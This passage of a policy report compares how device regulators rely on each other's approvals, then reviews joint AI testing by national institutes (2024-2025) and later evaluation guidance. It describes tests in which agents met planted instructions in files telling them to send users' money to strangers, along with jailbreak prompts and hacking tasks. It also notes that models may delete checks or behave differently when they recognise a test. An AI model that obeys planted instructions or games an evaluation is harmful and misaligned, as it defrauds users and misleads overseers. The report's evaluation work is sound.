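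Officials then found that the American system only partly resembles the European one. For example, the FDA compares most Class II devices with a product already on sale, while a European notified body assesses them against the regulation's own safety requirements. In April 2025 the government decided that FDA-authorised devices would have to meet certain conditions, and that private bodies would check them. According to minutes from Swissmedic (2026), the regulator still had to implement the motion in March 2026, and Switzerland also wants to keep its law equivalent to the EU's. Doing both could be awkward, because the EU may want assurance that a device admitted to Switzerland on the basis of an FDA letter cannot reach the EU market through a restored recognition agreement.

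| Who accepts what | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Switzerland: EU-certified devices | In force since May 2021, under Swiss law alone |
| Switzerland: FDA-authorised devices | Agreed in principle, with rules still in preparation in March 2026 |
| Great Britain: EU-certified devices | In force, with end dates in 2028 and 2030 under the 2023 regulations |
| Great Britain: devices approved by other regulators | Planned since 2024 |
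| Australia: devices approved by listed regulators | In force, with the TGA's own checks |
| Australia and the United Kingdom: some of each other's certificates | In force, by treaty |

### What a regulator should check before relying on another

The IMDRF's reliance playbook, N89, is advice for countries in this position. Regulators proposed it in 2024, when the FDA chaired the forum (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF publishes regulatory reliance playbook, document on selecting adverse event terminologies*), and the IMDRF published it in February 2026. The playbook recommends a series of checks, which the Swiss plan for American devices illustrates.

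1. **The regulator's own law.** Does it allow reliance at all? If the law is silent, the regulator can often rely on others by interpreting existing rules. Swiss law recognises only Swiss and EU conformity assessments, so the government has to amend its ordinances first.
2. **The other regulator's system.** An annex suggests five areas to examine: how the other country defines and classifies devices, how it controls them and enforces its rules, what manufacturers must submit and who reviews it, how it publishes its decisions, and anything else that matters, such as liability law or differences in medical practice. For most Class I devices the FDA does no review before sale, so Switzerland would have no American decision to rely on.
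3. **Access to information.** Public sources and the manufacturer's documents often suffice, and the IMDRF advises trying them first because a confidentiality agreement can take a long time to negotiate.
4. **Sameness of the device.** The regulator has to confirm that the device on offer is the one the other regulator reviewed. Brazil's definition of "essentially identical" covers the technical specifications, intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results. An infusion pump with different software in its European version might fail this test.
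5. **What happens afterwards.** The regulator needs a way to learn of recalls and design changes, and a rule for devices that the other country withdraws from sale.

If the two systems differ on one point, the regulator can ask for whatever the other system does not require. In one of the IMDRF's examples, a regulator requires yearly data on trends in device problems, and the regulator it relies on does not. The first regulator recognises the second's decisions on condition that manufacturers send it the data. The IMDRF also recommends that a regulator track where its own decisions differ from the other's, and why. This is useful because a lack of differences may mean that the regulator has stopped checking the other's decisions.

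IMDRF's *Implementation Report* (2026) covers 12 members. Australia, Brazil, the European Union and Singapore say they have implemented the playbook. Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States say they have done so in part. Switzerland and the United Kingdom have not implemented it.

This result is strange because Switzerland and Britain accept more foreign decisions than most of the others. Both accepted CE-marked devices under an earlier relationship with the EU and kept doing so to avoid shortages, without following the steps the IMDRF recommends. The EU accepts few outside decisions but reports full implementation, perhaps because its member states rely on each other's notified bodies. The grades are also early, since regulators may need at least a year to implement a new document.

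### Treaty or one-sided reliance?

One-sided acceptance can be very fast. Switzerland secured its supply of European devices this way within days, while repairing the treaty has taken more than five years so far. But Swiss and European law already matched in 2021, so most of the work was already done. Relying on the FDA requires no treaty either, but four years after parliament's vote Switzerland had not yet reported any device admitted that way. The similarity of the two systems seems to matter about as much as the choice between one-sided acceptance and a treaty.

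The treaty's main advantage is reciprocity. A Swiss hospital can buy a German implant under either arrangement, but only the treaty lets a Swiss manufacturer sell in Germany on a Swiss certificate. One-sided acceptance may also weaken a country's bargaining position. Because Switzerland kept its market open to EU-certified devices, European manufacturers had less reason to press the Commission for a settlement. Closing the market would have hurt Swiss patients first, so the government had little choice.

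One-sided reliance is legally easier to reverse than a treaty because no other government has to agree, and the IMDRF tells regulators to keep the right to change or end their programs. Britain's experience suggests that ending reliance is still difficult in practice. If Britain had stopped accepting CE-marked devices, thousands of manufacturers would have needed a second approval for a smaller market, and the government has preferred to move the deadline. The Swiss treaty was fragile because the EU could make its device chapter useless by declining to update it. The arbitration clause in the new version should make that more difficult.

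The new agreement commits Switzerland to following EU product law, but Switzerland has been doing so anyway, which weakens the usual objection that treaties mean a loss of control. When the EU gave manufacturers more time to move to its new device rules in 2023 and its new diagnostic test rules in 2024, the Swiss government matched both changes to secure supplies and keep its law equivalent, though it had no formal say in either decision. Under the treaty, Switzerland would follow the same rules but have a voice in drafting them.

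### Does reliance make small regulators dependent?

The case against reliance is that it weakens a regulator's ability to judge devices for itself. Reviewers who stop examining heart valves lose the skill, and after ten years they may be unable to tell when a foreign agency has made a mistake. A small country also inherits the priorities and delays of the regulator it relies on. If European notified bodies are slow to certify a new pump, Swiss patients wait too.

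A regulator that relies on published decisions also sees only what the other side chooses to publish. Switzerland lost its access to the European database overnight, for reasons unrelated to devices. Britain's AI institute has a comparable problem, since it depends on mostly American developers for access to their models. Small countries also have less influence over the common rules behind the decisions they rely on. Ramaley (2026) describes how the IMDRF and the Global Harmonization Working Party, another body that tries to align device rules, differ over who should take part and how much control such a body should have.

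Defenders of reliance reply that small regulators could never have reviewed most devices themselves. Without reliance, they argue, devices would wait longer for review, or manufacturers who find the market too small would not apply at all. Reliance lets these regulators use their few specialists where they add most, on devices that raise local problems or on monitoring after sale. The industry association APACMed (2026) argues that this can strengthen oversight as well as make regulation more efficient.

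Regulators also rely on smaller countries. Loh (2026) reports in *Q4 2025 Continues with Commitments to Market Data Transparency, Regulatory Reliance* that Malaysia, with more than 30 million people, recently added Singapore, with about six million, to the authorities in its reliance program. Malaysia seems to give more weight to expertise than to size.

The reply is convincing about efficiency but less so about the freedom to leave. A regulator with nobody left to do reviews can do little with a right to end reliance. It is better protected if it has several partners and keeps some reviewers of its own, as Australia does. The TGA accepts approvals from a list of regulators, and its staff still audit some applications. If one of those regulators became unreliable, the TGA could stop accepting its approvals and use the others. Switzerland will not have that option until its rules on FDA-authorised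 devices take effect.

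## Joint tests of AI models by national institutes, 2024 to 2025

A regulator that relies on a foreign approval assumes that its own reviewers would have reached much the same result. National AI institutes have tested this assumption by giving the same tasks to the same models and comparing scores. In their first comparison, three institutes' scores on a set of school mathematics problems differed by 6.5 percentage points, mostly because of software settings.

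### The Network's three exercises

The institutes ran these tests through the ten-member International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network published three joint exercises, one to coincide with its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and the others with later meetings in Paris in February 2025 and Vancouver in July 2025. The main aim each time was to learn how to test models, not to rank them. The institutes mostly chose models that anyone can download, so they seldom depended on a developer for access.

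### The pilot: three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published scores for two public tests that all three ran. GSM8K consists of school mathematics word problems. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about short texts, including some the texts do not answer, to test whether a model makes up answers.

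| Institute | Mathematics, first result | Mathematics, after correction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

For the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. The scores still differed, so the institutes exchanged code and read the model's answers together to find out why. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the rule the software used to extract the final number. A correct solution is marked wrong if the limit cuts it off before the last line or the software looks for the number in the wrong place.

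The correction cut the model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test from one problem in ten to about one in 26. An official who received only the first score could not have spotted the mistake, because 89.9% is a believable result. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one, more than the sum of their margins of error. The Network did not explain this gap. Britain may have used different worked examples, since only the other two institutes shared a set.

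The gap on the reading test was wider. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one on a measure that combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. No team had made a mistake, but they prompted the model differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples.

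The American score is more useful for learning what a determined user could get out of the model, though even that is a minimum. The British score may be a better guide to what a casual user would see. The institutes concluded that they should document such choices and report a range of scores. They also discussed registering their methods before a test begins, as medical researchers do for clinical trials.

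Only the American institute ran a third test, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, so the test may have understated what the model could do in other languages.

### Safety in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Telugu or Japanese. The institutes chose two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They took 699 English prompts from public test sets and translated all or some of them into nine other languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules).

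Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages. A third model graded each response as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Staff at the institutes then graded the same responses by hand, and their grade was final if the two differed. On average, staff accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The models scored slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but never by more than 10 to 15 points.

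The automated grader was much less reliable in some languages than in others. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. These rates are not strictly comparable, because jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement outside English and some languages were tested without them. The Canadian institute translated only 148 prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, none of them jailbreaking prompts.

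In the Japanese institute's figures, the grader missed many unacceptable responses but never rejected one that people accepted. People judged 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable, and the grader caught 41 of them. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30. A government that used the grader alone would have thought that about 90% of the first model's responses were acceptable, when people accepted only 80%. Most of the responses the grader missed began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

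The true disagreement may be even larger. According to the Japanese institute, the human graders could see which model had produced each response and how the automated grader had marked it, which probably brought some of their verdicts closer to the automated grader's.

Human reviewers also disagreed. Four Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts and sometimes changed their own on a second reading. In one case, the French and English responses to a question about disabling copyright controls were similar in content, but only the French reviewer thought they gave usable instructions. Such differences explain a minority of the gaps between languages, since the models' answers themselves differed in more than 80% of the cases where an English response and its counterpart in another language got different grades.

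Translation changed the meaning of some tests. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Differences in national law also affected the results. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law, and the copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A refusal that would have been correct elsewhere was therefore unnecessary there. Better measurement will not settle this kind of difference, because the countries' laws define the harm differently.

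Some responses passed only because the model had misunderstood the question. One Telugu answer about a private individual's parents consisted of jumbled, invented facts about a film star. The Canadian reviewers marked many such answers as harmless, but asked whether a tendency to produce nonsense might itself be dangerous.

Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems, which could have shown how much results vary between institutes using the same method. The main findings include no comparison of these reruns with Singapore's results.

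The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks. The Network published no scores, but it reported that members had learned from the November pilot, when they had spent time working out why their results differed. They avoided that work this time by agreeing on the prompts beforehand and all using the same British software, Inspect, to study the results.

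### Agents that leak, defraud or hack

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out using tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results, which the Network summarised in July 2025.

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. The tasks were of three kinds:

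- In 93 tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport.
- In 38 tasks, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger.
- In 25 tasks, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the planted instruction, or completed the ordinary task safely. The larger agent, Model A, passed 46% of the time on average, and the smaller one, Model B, passed 23%. Two other models served as automated graders and disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, though the tasks and models were different. This time the organisers kept the automated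 grades off the sheets that people filled in.

The graders were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In the Japanese institute's English results, one grader passed Model B on 72% of the ordinary tasks, while people passed it on 28%. The same grader passed Model A on 26% of its responses to planted instructions, while people passed it on 66%. When averaged, errors like these can partly cancel out and make a grader look more accurate than it is.

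Several institutes also quoted English results for comparison with their own languages. These figures should match, because they describe the same test, but some do not:

| English result | Pass rate by institute |
|---|---|
| Model A, all 156 tasks | Canada 57.1%, South Korea 59.5%, France 60% |
| Model A, 25 ordinary tasks | Australia 72%, France 72%, Japan 68% |
| Model B, 25 ordinary tasks | Australia 12%, Japan 28% |
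| Model B, 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions | Australia 23%, Japan 15% |

Japan warned that its model labels might not match the other institutes', but most of its other English figures are so close to Australia's that they almost certainly describe the same models.

In the third row, Australia counted three passes out of 25 and Japan counted seven. Australia put Model B's low score down mainly to failures in using the tools, and the rules were ambiguous about how to score these. A reviewer could mark a failed tool call as a fail, or as "not applicable" if they could not tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. Seah and colleagues found that some reviewers forced a verdict while others readily chose "not applicable". The differences in the first row are only four or five tasks, and may come from leaving such cases out of the total.

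The comparisons between languages have a more basic weakness, which is that different institutes graded different languages, so a gap between two languages may be a difference between reviewers. On the 13 fraud tasks with planted instructions, the Kenyan institute passed Model A every time in Kiswahili, while the Australian institute passed it 8% of the time in Mandarin. A model could conceivably behave that differently in two languages, but it seems at least as likely that the reviewers disagreed about how to grade an agent that had only copied the planted instruction as text. Having two institutes grade each language could have shown which explanation was right.

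A model can also appear safe because it lacks ability. Model B's leak rate was 8 percentage points lower in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers thought this was because the model was worse at following planted instructions written in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at it.

The simulated tools caused further problems. In one Hindi task, an agent failed because it translated people's names into English and the tool needed an exact match. In at least seven English runs, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. One made up a false identity as instructed, but added a warning to use such simulations responsibly. Results from such runs are weak evidence of how an agent would behave with real accounts and money.

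### Settings and faults in the hacking tests

Britain led the third exercise's cybersecurity strand. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members tested two downloadable models, E and F, on the 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode, another public set. Each model had ten attempts per task. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

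Success rates depended far more on the choice of tasks than on any of the settings. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68% of the Intercode tasks and 11% of the Cybench ones, and Model F solved 57% and 8%. Changing the prompt had no significant effect, and removing one of the tools had little effect because the models usually found a workaround. Raising the limit on how much text a model could use from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no additional successes.

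The rule for combining attempts would have made a large difference here, because Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same for 39. The average success rate became steadier over the first five attempts, and another five made little further difference.

The published accounts contradict each other on how two models responded to changes in temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. In the detailed results, Model E got worse at higher temperatures and Model F hardly changed, probably because other settings limited how random F's output could be. The list of key findings in the same document reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's summary. The institutes did not name the models, so outsiders can't rerun the test to check which account is correct.

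Faults in the test environment are probably the most important finding for anyone who wants to use another institute's results. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task required a file that agents could not download from inside the test environment, although it was available in an ordinary browser. Another task's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

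An automated scan also found internet problems in almost all of the roughly 40 Intercode tasks that the models usually failed, but in very few of the easier ones, so some tasks may have been hard only because the environment was broken. Seah and colleagues note that other routes to a solution existed and that stronger models would probably have found them. Even so, a government could have taken a low score as evidence of weak hacking ability when the cause was a missing internet connection.

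Both models are long out of date, and the finding about text limits in particular may not hold for stronger models, which can use a higher limit. The advice to read the transcripts and check that every task is solvable should stay useful for longer.

### Where the United States took part

The three exercises had different participants:

| Exercise | Led by | Others listed | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
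| Pilot, November 2024 | Singapore, United Kingdom, United States | Other members gave input | Co-led and ran tests |
| Second, February 2025 | Japan, Singapore, United Kingdom | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Gave "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests |
| Third, July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | Not listed |

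The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and the Australian government's page on the third exercise list the same nine participants. The Network's February 2025 summary credits the American institute with a contribution to the second exercise, though, and the third used the institute's version of the Cybench tasks. Japan AISI refers to ten participating countries, but may have been counting the Network's whole membership.

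Neither full report explains the American absence. A new administration took office three weeks before the second exercise came out and renamed the American institute in June 2025, so a change of priorities is a natural guess, though still a guess. The United States stayed in the Network. It hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST announced in February 2026 that CAISI would keep taking part in the Network's discussions and advocating for American interests there.

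### What the institutes can accept from each other

On the four-level scale, the exercises produced a shared but incomplete method. In the pilot, the three institutes started with their own settings and later agreed on what explained most of the differences. In the later exercises, the members used the same prompts, software and grading guide, but the reviewers still applied the guide differently.

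The members also shared evidence in a limited sense, since most of them graded responses that Singapore had generated. But they used this evidence to study the tests, not to make decisions about the models. The February 2025 summary warned readers against taking the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The institutes also hid which model had produced which score, and in the third exercise they did not name the models, so foreign officials could hardly use the results to act on a particular model.

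The published accounts include no case of a government using a joint test result in a decision. The joint device inspections under the 1998 agreement were few, but each one counted for regulatory purposes.

The AI institutes went further than the device regulators in one respect, by comparing their readings of the same responses and publishing the figures, which differ. The single audit program's pilot had dropped its test of whether several regulators would draw the same conclusions from the same reports. However, readers have to piece the institutes' comparison together from the national annexes, and the institutes set no target for agreement like the 80% the device regulators had planned.

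The Singaporean and Korean institutes continued joint testing in 2026. They tested agents on 12 routine tasks, such as employee onboarding, for five kinds of data leak, according to *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). The tests followed up a finding from the third exercise that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them. The whole Network does not seem to have held a fourth exercise by December 2026. Its members had turned to writing down what they agreed on, and in July they published guidance on testing language models automatically.

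## The first common guidance on testing language models

In the first week of December 2025, the directors of the AI institutes met in San Diego alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They renamed the Network and made testing methods its main focus. Seven months later, its members published their first common guidance, a 20-page document on one type of test.

### From San Diego to Seoul

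The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The old name no longer suited Britain and the United States, which had both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The UK government said the change reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of the technology, and announced that Britain would become the coordinator. The change was partly one of emphasis, since the joint tests had always been about methods.

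On 13 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, the Network published eight points of agreement from San Diego. In shortened form, from UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before designing it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- decide whether they want a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
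- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- describe each evaluation separately in a report
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

Evaluators are unlikely to object to any of these. The Network also listed five harder questions that it had not settled. Should evaluators start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how a model could cause harm? What should they test first if they can't test everything? How much should they disclose? How flexible should report templates be? And how should they test a complete AI product, as opposed to the model inside it?

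The guidance came out in July, when members met again in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, which test models they did not build, and especially for newcomers. It covers only automated evaluations that use existing sets of questions, known as benchmarks. In these evaluations, a program or another model grades the answers.

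### From a question to a score

*Best Practice*, the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, follows the order of an evaluator's work. Suppose a ministry hires a testing company to find out which of two models is better at graduate-level science.

The company first writes down what the results are for, then defines the *construct*, the ability it wants to measure. For example, it might narrow "graduate-level science" to "answering written questions in chemistry and biology", which leaves out laboratory skills. If some questions include graphs, the company should measure graph reading separately, because a model that can answer the chemistry may still fail if it misreads the graphs.

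**Choice of benchmarks.** The company surveys the public benchmarks, reads some of the questions by hand and records what each set measures. A benchmark on which every good model scores 95% cannot separate the two models. One that has been on the internet for years may be in their training data, so a high score could reflect memorization. The company also needs a comparison, such as how well human graduates do, because a score of 10% means little without one.

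The protocol is the set of procedures for the test, from the wording of the prompts to the grading. It should allow fair comparison between models, resemble real use and stay within budget. These aims conflict, and the Network leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice.

The company must not tune its prompts and settings on the questions used for the final score. The Network recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The company should also record the settings it tried and dropped.

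The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and on a small benchmark they leave few tasks to measure with. Only 8 to 12 of the 40 hacking tasks in Cybench, which the institutes used in their joint tests, would count towards the score.

The company tries a few test questions before paying for the full run. It keeps complete logs, including the grader's, and records the model version and settings. It labels each run so that nobody mistakes a trial for the final result.

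Staff debug a test by reading transcripts, especially of failures. A model may have misread the instructions, found the answers online or deleted the check it was supposed to pass. It may also have recognised that it was being tested and behaved differently. The Network warns that a model can do this without mentioning it in its output.

Another common fault is testing a degraded copy of the model. The same model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's, for instance because the provider has compressed it to save money. The Network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is practical, but it could bias results toward the developer's scores if evaluators look for errors mainly when their own scores differ.

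### Same marking, different questions asked

The most useful idea in the guidance is a distinction between how evaluators grade answers and how they get the model to produce them. Evaluators should always use the same criteria and the same grader for every model, but prompts and settings can differ. If the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best, evaluators should give each model the prompt that works for it, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. If the aim is to see how the models respond to one particular prompt, the evaluator has to hold the prompt constant.

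Much of the gap between the American and British reading scores in the 2024 pilot arose because the Americans had worked harder on their prompts. Under the new guidance, both approaches are legitimate if each institute states which question it was trying to answer.

Using the same grader does not guarantee comparable grading, as the Japanese results in the second joint exercise showed. The Network therefore wants evaluators to check automated grades against human ones on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders where possible.

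### When two scores disagree

Suppose two institutes test the same model on graduate-level science. Each draws its own random sample of 100 questions from a large pool and lets the model try each question once. If one reports 40% and the other 48%, the difference could be due to chance.

A score based on 100 questions depends partly on which questions happened to be in the sample. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, which for a share *p* of *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the first institute it is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 percentage points, and for the second it is 5.0. The standard error of the difference combines the two:

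√(4.9² + 5.0²) ≈ 7.0 points

The 8-point gap is therefore about 1.1 standard errors. Even if the institutes had used identical methods, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time, so a foreign official should not conclude anything from it.

With 1,000 questions each, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points, and the same gap is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 10,000, so the institutes almost certainly did something differently. About 300 questions each would have been enough for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

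The Canadian institute makes a similar point in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a document from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. The institute wants almost all evaluations to include such intervals. The report NIST AI 800-3 proposes more elaborate statistical models that also estimate how hard each question is.

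Statistics can show that the two institutes' methods differed, but not how. For that, an official would need to know several other things:

| What each institute should report | How it could produce the gap |
|---|---|
| Which questions it used, and whether it tuned its prompts on any of them | One set was harder, or one institute practised on the test |
| Attempts per question, and the rule for combining them | Counting any success in several attempts gives a higher score than an average |
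| Prompts and settings, including reasoning effort and the limit on answer length | A low limit cuts off correct answers |
| Model version and provider | One institute tested a degraded copy |
| Whether the model's safeguards were on | Refusals counted as wrong answers |
| The grading criteria and the grader's agreement with people | One grader was more lenient |

The institutes could learn more with fewer questions if they both used the same ones. They could then compare results question by question, and chance differences between their samples of questions would no longer affect the comparison. Suppose their results agree on 92 of 100 questions, and on the other eight the second institute's run was right and the first's was wrong. The gap is still 8 points, but if each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way only once in 128 tries. Chance is now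 a poor explanation, and the institutes have used about a third of the questions that separate samples would have needed.

The guidance calls for most of the items in the table. It recommends that evaluators document each setting, run several attempts per question and report uncertainty, though the advice on uncertainty appears in a list of common bugs. It includes no standard report form, so two institutes could follow it and still describe their tests in ways that are hard to compare.

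### An American draft and British software

Much of the text comes from an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI published on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March.

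The Network's guidance follows the first two parts closely and refers readers to the American draft for detail at most steps. It has no counterpart to the third part, which covers statistical analysis, sharing evaluation details and wording claims carefully. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes that part in its practice-by-practice review of the draft.

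The two documents use some different terms. The Network uses "capability elicitation" where the American document uses "performance optimisation". The Network also uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, which many others call a benchmark, and explains this in a footnote.

On the day the Network published its February consensus, the American institute, CAISI, issued its own account, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI said the consensus reflected many of its efforts, including the draft. It said it took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". The British account was about building trust and shared understanding.

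The two accounts are compatible. A government that writes the first draft has less to change later, and its companies already know the rules, so promoting its own methods abroad serves both aims. Three device regulators had done the same when the IMDRF adopted their machine learning principles almost unchanged. Nothing in the Network's text looks like a concession to American commercial interests, and most of it would be good practice in any country. But the other members depend on a document that one member can revise or withdraw on its own.

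Britain's main contribution is Inspect, its institute's software for running evaluations. The program sends questions to a model, handles errors, records everything and includes many public benchmarks. The Network recommends it alongside Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore. Evaluators who share software do not have to write their own code for each test, which removes one source of mistakes, and they can rerun each other's tests more easily.

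Shared software may do more than the guidance to make results consistent, because evaluators can misread a recommendation but all get the same default settings. They must still choose the prompt and decide how many attempts are fair. A fault in the software would produce the same wrong score in every country, and the agreement between institutes would make the score look reliable.

Besides the American draft and Inspect, the guidance draws on a Singaporean handbook for testing applications, a British protocol for elicitation and a joint British and American paper on reading logs. These sources come from the three countries that led the 2024 pilot.

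### What the guidance leaves out

The Network lists what the document does not cover:

- tests of safeguards, including attempts to make a model break its rules
- tests of agents
- tests of what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of human uplift, which measure whether a model helps people do something better than they could with, say, an internet search
- tests that need experts to judge whether a model performs at a professional level
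- open-world evaluations, a newer field
- the construction of new evaluations
- the interpretation of results.

Three of the February points are also missing: advice on describing each evaluation separately, on explaining the main findings to non-specialists, and on testing in different languages and cultures, although the institutes had spent a whole joint exercise on the last of these.

Most of the subjects the guidance omits are ones that matter for decisions about the most capable models. A government worried about biological weapons wants to know whether a model helps a novice make one and whether the model's safeguards hold. A score on a public set of biology questions is only weak evidence about either. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it cannot help two governments agree on what a given score means.

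The members may have agreed where the least was at stake. The advice is for outside evaluators, it is voluntary, and no institute has promised to follow it in its own work. Public benchmarks also raise few secrecy problems, as the members noted in February. Similarly, most device regulators adopted the common definition of medical software, but far fewer adopted the common submission format.

The guidance may have focused on automated benchmarks for practical reasons. They are the cheapest tests to run, and the Network expected new evaluators to start with them. Methods for testing agents are also less settled, as the institutes had learned when their reviewers graded the same agents differently. Technical difficulty and political caution would have led to much the same document, so the guidance alone isn't enough to tell which mattered more. The Network has said it will pay particular attention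 to agents next. Guidance on agents would show that it can deal with a technically difficult subject, but guidance on safeguards would be a better test of its willingness to deal with a sensitive one.

Members answered four of the five open questions separately, in a series of posts, none of which is a common position. The EU's AI Office wrote about risks, France about priorities, Singapore about testing complete products and Canada about disclosure. France's institute advises evaluators to start with the decision their work is meant to inform and to ask which results would change it.

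Singapore AISI's contribution, *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), shows how far the Network is from common pass marks. A customer service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous version might pay out the wrong refund. How serious either error is depends on the business and the law, so there is no universal threshold. The institute suggests naming some failures that are never acceptable and otherwise comparing the product with its earlier version, similar products or people doing the same job. It acknowledges that results are hard to compare across products.

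The United States is moving in that direction too. In August, NIST released another draft that gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on standard ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). An organisation can probably learn more about its own product from tailored tests, but the results are harder to compare across borders.

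The Princeton researchers had a different objection to benchmark scores, which don't show whether a model fails the same questions each time. Two models can both score 70%, but one always fails the same 30% of questions while the other fails a different 30% on each run. Only the first model's owner can keep it away from the tasks it fails. In their study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They ran each task five times and wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The Network recommends several attempts but lets evaluators weigh them against the cost.

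### What evaluators should disclose

An official who wants to use a foreign test result needs the details in the table above, but some of them are dangerous to publish or lose their value once public. The Canadian institute has done the most to work out how to handle this. It starts from maximum transparency, and says evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, and any relationship with the developer.

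ISED makes three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold questions that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and the tricks that got a model to break its rules. They should also keep back part of any test set, because developers may otherwise train their next models on it, deliberately or not. The private part also works as a check, since a model that scores much better on the published questions than on the private ones was probably trained on the published ones. The institute thinks evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion, since developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training questions.

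The amount of detail should depend on the reader. The public would get a description of the test and perhaps some invented sample questions. Governments and members of the Network could receive more sensitive material under controls, and a developer would learn the specific weaknesses of its own model.

Regulators in the single audit program for devices share full reports in much the same way, which requires confidentiality arrangements. The Canadian institute proposes a secure channel but does not set out its legal terms.

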